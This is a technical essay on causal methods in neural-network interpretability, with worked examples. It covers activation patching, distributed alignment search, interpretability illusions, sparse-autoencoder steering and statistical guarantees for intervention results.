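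The activations of a layer with n units form a vector h in an n-dimensional space, where each unit is one axis. A direction is a vector u of length 1, and the layer's value along it is u · h, a weighted sum of the units' activations. For two units with activations (2, 1), the value along (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the network represents one concept along (0.6, 0.8) and another along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), a change in either concept changes both units. Several directions together span a subspace, which can represent a concept that needs more than one number.

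Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trace this idea to research from 1986. Its usual modern form is the linear representation hypothesis, which Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write as

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

with one vector for each concept present. They point out that a sum of this kind cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1 if the concepts are just the three numbers. Their alternative has a vector for each number and a vector for each position, and multiplies the two together before adding up the results. Changing the second number from 1 to 5 then adds the same vector to h whatever the other numbers are.

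They tested this on small networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced a network's hidden state with the one their fitted formula predicted, the network still produced the correct sequence 99.97% of the time on average. The formula fitted large language models less closely, explaining over 60% of the variance on simple sentences.

### Rotate, swap, rotate back

To patch a direction, a researcher rotates the activations so that the direction becomes a coordinate of its own, copies that coordinate from another run, and rotates the result back. The run that receives the value is the *base* and the run that supplies it is the *source*. For a single direction u, the three steps amount to

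h_new = h_base + (u · h_source − u · h_base) u.

Everything perpendicular to u keeps its value from the base run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

An example from Geiger and colleagues has two inputs, p and q, each of which is 0 or 1. The network computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
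h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
o = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

and answers "true" if o is above 0. (The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°.)

| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Suppose a network computes "p and q", and we think it stores p in one place and q in another before combining them. Take p = 0, q = 1 as the base input and p = 1, q = 1 as the source input. If we are right, copying only the stored value of p from the source run into the base run should make the network answer "true", as if both inputs were 1.

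Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false" and the hypothesis seems wrong. But each unit holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the activations back by 20° gives

z₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
z₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂,

which are equal to p and q. The base is now (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying z₁ changes the base to (1, 1), and rotating that back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The output is 0.08, and the network answers "true", as predicted. The network did store p and q separately, but not in separate units.

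### Stating an algorithm and testing it

This example already contains the main idea of *causal abstraction*, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. Circuit discovery starts with the network's components and then tries to work out what they do. Causal abstraction starts with a complete algorithm, an order that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where":

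1. Write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables.
2. Choose a part of the network, such as a subspace of one layer, for each variable.
3. Take a base input and a source input, and calculate what the algorithm would output on the base if one variable had its value from the source.
4. Make the same swap in the network and compare the two outputs.

Step 4 is an *interchange intervention*. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree. An IIA of 1 means that every swap tested has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

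The test can reject an algorithm that a probe would support. In the network that adds three digits in one step, a probe finds i + j in a hidden unit that does not affect the output. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, replacing i + j with its source value would give 9 + 3 = 12 if the network used that unit, but the output stays at 6.

The network that computes "p and q" has 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Copying h₁ gives the output the algorithm predicts in 15 of them, an IIA of 0.94, and copying z₁ does so in all 16. But an IIA means little without a baseline. Here the algorithm predicts "false" for 12 of the 16 pairs, so a network that always answered "false" would score 0.75.

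### Distributed alignment search

We could work out the right rotation here because we knew the weights. In a larger network, *distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent. Geiger and colleagues keep the network and the algorithm fixed and adjust only the rotation, to bring the network's outputs after each swap closer to the ones the algorithm predicts.

The main DAS experiment used a small network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and has to answer "true" if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or if neither does. The natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. DAS found a rotation of the first layer with an IIA of 1.00 for this algorithm. The best match between the algorithm's variables and groups of neighbouring neurons reached 0.60, and the arrangement of single neurons closest to the learned rotation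 reached 0.73. Another algorithm, which stores only the identity of the first object, never got above 0.55, although it would solve the task equally well. All these scores come from the data used to learn the rotation, so some overfitting is possible.

A high IIA can be misleading about what a variable contains, because the network might store w and x themselves and compare them in a later layer. Geiger and colleagues tested this by learning a second rotation inside the subspace they had found and trying to swap the identity of w alone. The IIA was about 0.51, close to chance, so this subspace seems to represent whether the objects match rather than what they are.

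The same test had the opposite result in BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But they could swap the identity of a word within it with an IIA of up to 0.98. What looked like a representation of a relation was a pair of words, and a later part of the model presumably compared them. (The scores for groups of neurons in this experiment are identical to those in the first one, to two decimals in all nine cases, which is probably a copying error. The comparison with single neurons doesn't have this problem, and none of those scores exceeded 0.51.)

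Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks. It could not raise the IIA above chance in small layers, but the IIA increased in layers far larger than the 16 input numbers, because DAS could search over many more random directions. A researcher who applies DAS to a large model therefore needs to rule out this kind of accidental success.

### How Alpaca checks a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca's task was to say yes only if a price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They also extended DAS to learn how many coordinates each variable needs, since trying every size by hand would take too long for an activation with 4,096 numbers.

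They compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly, so the answers alone could not distinguish them.

| Algorithm | Variables swapped | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Both limits | Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
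| Range | Both limits, stored together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the base price is 9.50 and the source price is 3.50, with the same limits of 1.30 and 8.55. If Alpaca checks each limit separately, copying the result of the upper-limit check from source to base should change the answer from no to yes. If it uses the midpoint of the limits, copying the midpoint should change nothing, because it is the same in both prompts.

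The first two algorithms fit much better than the others, and they are compatible, since one is the other with a variable left out. The results of the comparisons appeared around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and later at the last token, just before the answer. Each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the activation's dimensions. An IIA of 0.90 can exceed the model's accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes corrects one of the model's mistakes.

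Wu and colleagues then kept the learned rotation and changed the task. A rotation learned with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 worked equally well with 2.51 and 5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the best IIA only to 0.83. When the answer words changed, the IIA fell mainly in the last layers at the final token, which is consistent with the model turning its conclusion into a word there.

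On an untrained model with the same design, the learned rotations reached an IIA of up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer (0.66). When Wu and colleagues repeated the changes to the task, the IIA fell to 0. The result for Alpaca is therefore unlikely to be an accident of searching a very large space. It doesn't prove that Alpaca has no representation of the midpoint, because a rotation could miss a strongly nonlinear one. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that even when the IIA is perfect, other descriptions of the same network could be correct.

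### A disconnected direction that seems to work

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching a subspace can change the output exactly as predicted even if the network does not use the information in that subspace. The patch works by activating a *dormant* pathway, which could affect the output but does not normally take part in the behaviour.

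The example network needs only one more unit to show this. Let D be 0 for both inputs, and let the output be

y = A + 2B + 3AB + 12D.

C still copies the input and has no effect on y, so C is disconnected. D could have a large effect but never changes, so D is dormant. We run the network on x = 0 and copy values from x = 1, leaving A and B alone.

| What we copy from x = 1 | C | D | y |
|---|---|---|---|
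| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The direction halfway between C and D | ½ | ½ | 6 |

In the last row, u is (1, 1)/√2. The value along u differs between the two inputs only because C differs, but patching along u changes C and D equally. The change in D raises y to 6, the network's output on x = 1. The reverse swap lowers y from 6 to 0. The direction therefore has perfect IIA for x, although in a normal run x affects y only through A and B. DAS searches for any rotation that gives the predicted outputs, so it could easily select this one.

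Makelov and colleagues conclude that researchers who patch subspaces need additional evidence, not that they should stop. The table suggests one easy check, which is to compare patching a direction with patching the whole component that contains it. Patching C and D together copies everything the chosen direction could contain, yet it has no effect. When patching a direction has a much larger effect than patching its whole component, the result is suspect.

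In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the definition of an illusion. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet this definition, so a test based on it can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the patches.

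The example network shows how the choice of test inputs can matter. Suppose some other inputs have x = 0 but D = 1, so that y is 12. Switching x to 1 there would raise y to 18. But copying the value along u from an original input with x = 1 leaves y at 12, because the two states, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have the same value along u. Testing on such inputs would therefore show that the direction fails. The reply is convincing on this point, and the tests on Alpaca with new limits and new wording are an attempt at the same kind of check. But D is dormant only on the inputs tried, and a researcher may not know which inputs would activate it.

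### Maps that can fit anything

A rotation is only one way to separate the variables in an activation. Causal abstraction itself allows any invertible map, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test empty. With an unrestricted map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, provided that five conditions hold:

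- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

If every input has its own activation, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's variables, and write each one to a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map turns the new combination of values into an activation that produces the required answer. This can work even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm, because the network only has to encode the input and have some activation that produces each answer.

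The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some maps. They returned to the task with two pairs of objects and compared three kinds: one that used the neurons as they were, a linear map as in DAS, and a nonlinear map made from an invertible neural network. The linear map worked in the first layer but much less well in the third, as in the original study. The nonlinear map worked almost perfectly in every layer. On untrained networks, which cannot do the task, the nonlinear map achieved an IIA of over 80% on examples it had not seen.

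They also tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm with one variable that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps reached a nearly perfect IIA in untrained models of every size, so a near-perfect fit does not require the theorem's last condition. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but the most powerful map fitted it almost perfectly from the beginning. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

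The map is restricted to a rotation, which can select and recombine directions but cannot compute whether two objects match or which name appears twice. So if swapping rotated coordinates works on new examples, the network has probably done most of that computation itself. A success is informative because the test can fail, as it did on the untrained Pythia models.

The drawback of this restriction is that it assumes networks represent the relevant variables linearly. In the third layer of the small network, the linear map may have failed because the variables were no longer there, or because they were there in a nonlinear form. The nonlinear map succeeded, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same kind of map also succeeded on untrained networks. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an old debate about probes, in which the concern is that a complex probe might compute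 a property that the network never did. Zhang and McCoy's results independently support the linear assumption to some extent, but they chose sequences and sentences with a fixed structure, where it was easy to guess which concepts the network would represent.

Linearity is also only a limited safeguard. Wu and colleagues' rotation for Alpaca had 16.8 million parameters, which is why the tests on the untrained model and the new prompts were important.

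### Features from sparse autoencoders

DAS can only look for variables in an algorithm that someone has thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds directions without one. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the strength of that direction on the current input. The strengths are never negative, and training keeps most of them at 0 on any one input. A direction together with its strength is a *feature*. A layer can have far more features than units.

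Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, include SAEs in the same general theory as patching and DAS, along with *steering*, an intervention that pushes an activation along a chosen direction. To ablate feature i, a researcher subtracts its current contribution. To steer with it, the researcher adds a fixed amount:

ablation: h_new = h − fᵢdᵢ
steering: h_new = h + αm dᵢ.

Here m is usually the highest strength the feature reaches on a collection of texts, and the researcher chooses α. A negative α suppresses the feature. If the feature is inactive, ablation does nothing, but steering still changes the activation.

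The two interventions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two features, each with a maximum strength of 1, both promote a behaviour whose strength is y = f₁ + f₂, limited to the range 0 to 1.

| Intervention | f₁ | f₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, behaviour present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Steer feature 1 with α = −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| None, behaviour absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
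| Steer feature 1 with α = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Feature 1 seems irrelevant when ablated but seems to control the behaviour when steered. The results differ because ablation measures what the feature adds to this run while feature 2 stays on, whereas steering measures what a strong push along the feature's direction can do.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, represents who is speaking: its default Assistant voice, a role such as a teacher or a talking dog, or a character in a story. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it. They suggest this is because an SAE often splits one concept into several features, so the others still carry it, and because the model can recover the same information from another position in the text.

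They therefore steered in both directions, with α at 2 and −2, and generated 72 texts for each feature. Another language model compared these with normal texts and described any consistent change. Its judgements matched a human annotator's with 92% accuracy. They kept a feature only if its effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts in at least two of six groups.

Danilov and colleagues chose prompts that express strong emotions, partly because of work by Sofroniew and colleagues earlier in 2026 on emotion concepts in language models. According to Danilov and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the activation just before a model's first generated token predicts the emotion the model then expresses. This suggests where to look for features to steer.

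Two features in layer 9 seemed to separate playing a character from speaking as the Assistant. The first was active in 7.7% of ordinary Assistant conversations, in 91 to 100% of conversations with an assigned role, and in every text where the user asked for a story. Steering either feature up made the text more literary and gave characters more depth, while steering them down made the text read like an Assistant describing how it would play the part. The second feature was also active in 23% of the Assistant conversations in which the user expressed stress, and the Assistant sometimes became theatrical when it was active.

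Several features had an effect that ablation in Assistant conversations could not have revealed. Of the features that made writing more literary, 11 brought back the Assistant's voice when steered down. Nine of these had less than 1% of their total activation in Assistant conversations, so there was almost nothing to ablate there. In stories, where they are active, subtracting twice their maximum strength goes well beyond switching them off, because it pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

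Steering also produces effects too easily. Danilov and colleagues repeated the procedure with 50 random directions in each of three layers, scaling each direction to the same strengths as the real features.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions that passed the steering test | 72% | 60% | 40% |
| Of those, directions without a clear common effect | 69% | 77% | 85% |
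| Real features without a clear common effect | 26% | 26% | 21% |

Most random directions in layers 9 and 17 also changed the text consistently, so a consistent change is weak evidence that a feature has a particular function. A specific change, such as bringing out the Assistant's identity or habits, is better evidence. None of the 86 random directions that passed did this, while 15 of the 529 real features did. If random directions had done so as often as real features in the same layer, we would expect three or four cases, so finding none is suggestive but not conclusive.

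In a gentler test, Danilov and colleagues steered each feature by a quarter to a half of a typical feature's maximum. They measured how far this moved later layers along the difference between the average activation in role-play and the average activation in Assistant conversations, then subtracted the movement expected from a random SAE feature pointing equally far in that direction. At the layer where each effect was largest, all 11 literary features moved the model towards role-play when steered up and towards the Assistant when steered down. The excess was between 1.0 and 3.7 standard deviations of the random features' effects. The evidence is good for some of the 11 features but weak for others, because choosing the best layer for each feature inflates these figures and an excess of one standard deviation would not be unusual for a random feature.

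## When an intervention gives a misleading answer

Steering a feature at twice its maximum strength can put a layer into a state that no ordinary text would produce. The output may then depend on parts of the network that do nothing in ordinary runs. Activation patching can cause the same problem, even when every copied value is an ordinary one. An intervention without this problem can still mislead a researcher who tries too few inputs or claims more than the experiment measured.

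### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

Suppose a layer has two units, and on ordinary inputs its activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the second unit's value from the second run into the first gives (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.41, from the origin. This is outside the circle, even though each value occurs on an ordinary input.

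*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this is hard to avoid, because swapping units always produces another ordinary state only if every combination of the units' ordinary values is itself ordinary. The example network doesn't meet this condition, since A and B are always equal, so some swaps must produce states that aren't ordinary. The proof doesn't show how many swaps do this or how far the resulting states are from ordinary ones.

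Choosing a better direction can keep an intervention from creating a state that no input produces. In the network that computes "p and q", copying h₁ into the run with p = 0 and q = 1 creates such a state, (0.60, 0.94). Copying the rotated coordinate z₁ instead always gives a state that one of the four inputs produces, because p and q can take any combination of values.

The paper also measured how far three methods move the activations of real language models. The first, mean-difference patching, takes the average activations of two groups of inputs and adds the difference between them to an activation. The second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third makes the swaps that distributed alignment search (DAS) uses in the price task of Wu and colleagues. The paper used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one set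 of points has to move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between sets of ordinary activations. The paper says that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, since some divergence has no effect.

### Hidden pathways

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. In the example network, setting C to 100, a value it never takes, leaves y the same. In general, if the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't change the final output may still alter a layer in between, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

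The paper calls divergence "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. One of its examples is small enough to check by hand. A layer with four units feeds into three more:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers "yes" if their sum s is above 0. It has only four ordinary states, two for each answer. Mean-difference patching takes the average "yes" state minus the average "no" state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to each "no" state.

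| State of the layer | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | yes |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | yes |

The patch changes both answers to "yes", but when it starts from (0, 0, 1, 0), the "yes" comes entirely from u₃, which is 0 on every ordinary input. The changed answers are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the network represents its answer along this direction. Makelov and colleagues' dormant subspaces cause a similar problem, but the researcher found this direction by subtracting two averages, not by searching for one that worked.

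A hidden pathway can also have effects that the test inputs don't reveal. The paper extends this network with a third answer, which depends on u₃ and on a number supplied by the context. On ordinary inputs, the network gives the third answer only if that number exceeds 1.25, but after the patch to (0, 0, 1, 0), the threshold drops to 0.75. Someone who tests the patch only with numbers below 0.75 will see "yes" every time and won't detect the change.

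One safeguard is to look for units that are on in the patched run but never in ordinary runs, which would identify u₃. Another is to move the patched state to the nearest point between ordinary "yes" states and check whether the effect remains. In this network, both patched states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where s is 0 and the effect disappears. This check can be too strict, since the midpoint between two ordinary states need not be ordinary. The paper also recommends reporting how far an intervention diverges and repeating it in different contexts, although nobody can test every context.

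### Training swaps to stay close to ordinary states

DAS normally chooses its rotation only by the answers that the swaps produce. The paper adds a second objective, which pulls each patched activation ĥ towards a target h*. The target is the average of ordinary activations that have the values the swap was supposed to produce:

loss = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*).

The first term penalises distance and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In the price task, giving this loss a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

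A modified version applies only to the directions that carry the variables. On artificial data with ten classes, using it instead of the ordinary objective reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 0.99 with both. Across 30 training runs, rotations with less divergence also tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on (R² = 0.73). This is some evidence that staying close to ordinary states has practical value, but only in a very simple setting.

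Computing the loss also requires ordinary activations to average. Few of the existing prompts in the price task had the required values, so the researchers generated new prompts. In the example network, no input turns A on and leaves B off, so the loss has no target for a patch to A alone. Even when divergence is reduced, a hidden pathway may still be active, as the paper acknowledges.

### Results that depend on the test

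An intervention can keep activations within their ordinary range and still support only a narrow claim. Asiaee gives an example with a small classifier of handwritten digits. One reduced version of the network kept only half of a 512-unit layer, the 256 units whose activations varied most. To compare it with the original, Asiaee swapped the values of random units between images in both networks and counted how often the two gave the same answer.

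When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the original and reduced networks agreed 99.0% of the time, but at 50% they agreed only 68.9% of the time. So whether the reduced network preserves the original's causal behaviour depends on which interventions are considered. The result also depended on the measure: in a separate comparison at 50%, the estimated fidelity was 0.674 when the score counted changed answers and 0.578 when it used a form of KL divergence. With milder swaps, the difference between measures was too small to detect.

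In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose using Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to match claims to evidence. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Example of a claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in this layer predict refusal | A probe |
| Intervention | Changing this layer changes how often the model refuses | Patching, ablation or steering |
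| Counterfactual | On this prompt, a different activation would have led to refusal | A comparison for the same prompt, with a stated choice of what to hold fixed |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the level above. Joshi and colleagues put statements such as "the model encodes X" or "this is the circuit" at the top level, because such wording can imply that a component is necessary or that no other explanation would work. Patching can show that a set of heads is enough to change an answer on the tested prompts, but another set might also be enough.

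The top level seems to include some questions that are much harder than others. Rerunning a prompt with a different activation shows how that change affects the output for that prompt, but no single rerun can show that a circuit is unique or that a direction means "refusal" and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both noising and denoising, which helps establish necessity but not uniqueness.

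They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used language that could imply a higher level than the method supports. The gap was one level for 41.1% of claims and two levels for 12.4%, typically where a paper used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%.

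These numbers measure how readers could interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using them as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The rate falls to 47.0% if "the circuit" means only the circuit that the researchers found, and Joshi and colleagues give 47 to 54% as the robust range. A language model did the main labelling under human supervision. When the same model was run again through an automated procedure, it labelled only 41.9% of claims as having a gap, so the true uncertainty is wider than that range.

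### Stating what has to be true

Several explanations can fit the same intervention. Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, therefore want researchers to state their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the measured effect would establish the causal claim. For activation patching, they list three:

- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways behind the behaviour.
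- The patch does not activate other pathways that are normally dormant.
- The output measure captures the behaviour that the claim is about.

A high score doesn't show that these conditions hold. For example, a patch can restore the whole logit difference through a dormant pathway. Using sparse autoencoders adds assumptions, including that they recover the model's true features and that those features have no simpler parts. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same model. Steering with a feature can show that it affects the output, but not that another autoencoder would have found the same feature.

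Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, and none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed these assumptions in part, and four did not state them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so partly. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person classified them all, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

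Lin and Liu also had two people code 30 papers. The coders again found no paper with a dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear, so this result adds almost nothing to the first audit. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders.

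They may also have coded the indirect-object circuit too harshly, marking it as having no test that could count against its claim. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. They didn't call completeness an assumption, but a reader could see that it didn't hold.

Lin and Liu propose that a paper state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, test each important one or say what result would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. They accept that such sections could become a formality, and want reviewers to check whether the assumptions and tests have substance.

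Even a stated assumption may not settle how to interpret a failed experiment. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with two invented researchers. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that fixing B will leave A unchanged. When Omar fixes B and A changes, she replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts his intervention only if the result agrees with her prediction, so no experiment could prove her wrong.

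Jørgensen and colleagues discuss causal models in general, but a similar problem arises in neural networks. After a failed swap, a researcher can always say that the patch changed the wrong subspace and look for another. DAS automates this search. An experiment can be evidence against the algorithm only if the researcher settles on the subspace first and then tries new inputs, as Wu and colleagues did with Alpaca.

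### Circuits that change with the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's effect varies widely from one input to the next. Circuit discovery averages these effects over a sample of inputs, so its results depend on which inputs are sampled. Fast approximations such as edge attribution patching add further error. Small changes to the data or the method's settings can therefore produce very different circuits.

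Suppose two connections have average effects of 0.30 and 0.25, and the effects vary independently between prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A sample of 100 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 about 1% of the time. A discovery method makes thousands of such comparisons, so even with a fairly large sample, some connections near the cutoff will be included in the circuit or left out by chance.

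Some of this variation isn't error. If a model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of sentences, as Finlayson and colleagues found for agreement, the circuit will change with the mixture of sentences. And if two components duplicate each other, the circuit found from one sample might include the first and the circuit found from another might include the second, with equally good results. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are. Reporting whether the alternative circuits behave alike would also help, since that shows whether their differences matter.

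### Guarantees that allow repeated checking

Asiaee's procedure puts error guarantees on the scores from interventions. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a measure that scores each result from 0 to 1. The claim is about the average score over those inputs and interventions, and the procedure gives an interval for that average.

A sample of 738 runs guarantees a margin of 0.05 only if the researcher chose that number in advance. Someone who checks after every run and stops when the result looks good has many more chances to be misled by luck. Asiaee's simplest solution divides the permitted risk δ among all possible stopping points, giving run n a share of

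δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals at every stopping point are all correct. For δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.11 after 738 runs, and reaching a margin of 0.05 takes about 4,200 runs.

A second method needs far fewer runs when the scores vary little. Take a possible value m for the true average and imagine a gambler who bets that it is too low. Each score Y multiplies the gambler's money by

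1 + λ(Y − m),

where the gambler chooses λ before seeing the score. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 5%. A researcher can therefore reject m once that happens. If every score is 0.97, m is 0.90 and λ is 0.5, the money grows by 3.5% per run and passes 20 times its starting value after 88 runs.

Asiaee applied both methods to five sets of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. These sets restored 95.9% to 97.2% of the difference between the corrupted and clean runs. The betting method needed 102 to 118 runs to establish that the true average was at least 90%. The simpler method needed nearly 2,000 runs for the three largest sets and couldn't establish this within 2,000 runs for the other two.

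This guarantees only the score, not the explanation. The smallest set consists of the three name movers, which write the answer near the end of the computation, so its 96.4% score is weak evidence of how the model chose the name. The procedure also cuts off scores at 0 and 1, so a patch that overshoots counts as a complete success. Asiaee says that the method estimates an effect reliably but does not solve the identification problem.

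Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this by weighting the results. If a kind of intervention should make up 1% of the tests but the researcher uses it in 10% of them, each of its results counts for a tenth as much. The weighting keeps the average correct, but concentrating on likely failures did not save runs overall. A sampler that learned from earlier failures took a median of 118 runs to establish that a network's fidelity was below 0.70 in one task, compared with 88 for ordinary random sampling. In a task that required showing that fidelity was at least 0.90, it took a median of 3,800 runs, compared with 1,217 for random sampling.

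Choosing the best result from many components requires a further correction for the number of tests. Testing 144 heads with a 5% risk of error for each could produce about seven false results by chance. Dividing the 5% by 144 limits the risk of even one false result to 5%, but widens the confidence intervals.

### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Some researchers think interpretability doesn't need to meet all these standards. Lin and Liu consider the objection that the field is engineering rather than causal science, and reply that their protocol applies only to papers that make causal claims. Joshi and colleagues discuss a more developed position, which they attribute to a 2025 article by Nanda and others. On this view, researchers should choose measurable tasks that would bring them closer to a practical goal, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks.

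The argument for this is strong where the usual internal measures reveal little. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the concepts the model uses, but a researcher can measure directly whether its features help detect harmful requests. Interventions have also produced useful results without a complete explanation or proof that the researchers had found the only mechanism. Switching off 20 units removed visible flaws from GAN images, and a robot model worked almost as well with one connection to its action expert as with all 36.

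Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would also succeed at the task but fail at the real goal. They cite edits that stopped working on paraphrased prompts, and probes on autoencoder features that failed on new kinds of data. Researchers can catch many of these failures with more varied tests, without identifying the mechanism. But they have to think of the right variations, and knowing the mechanism can suggest which ones to try.

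A purely practical test can't distinguish the three edits to the example network that change y from 6 to 0 at x = 1, because all three give the right output for both values of x. But if a new kind of input turns A and B on and leaves C off, the edits to A and B still give 0, while the edit to C gives 6. A researcher who knew that C had no effect in the original network would have had a reason to check whether C always follows A and B.

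If a failure would do little harm, monitoring the edit and repairing it when necessary may take less work than working out the mechanism beforehand. That is a poor option when the first failure could be serious, and Joshi and colleagues argue for identification with such safety-critical uses in mind.
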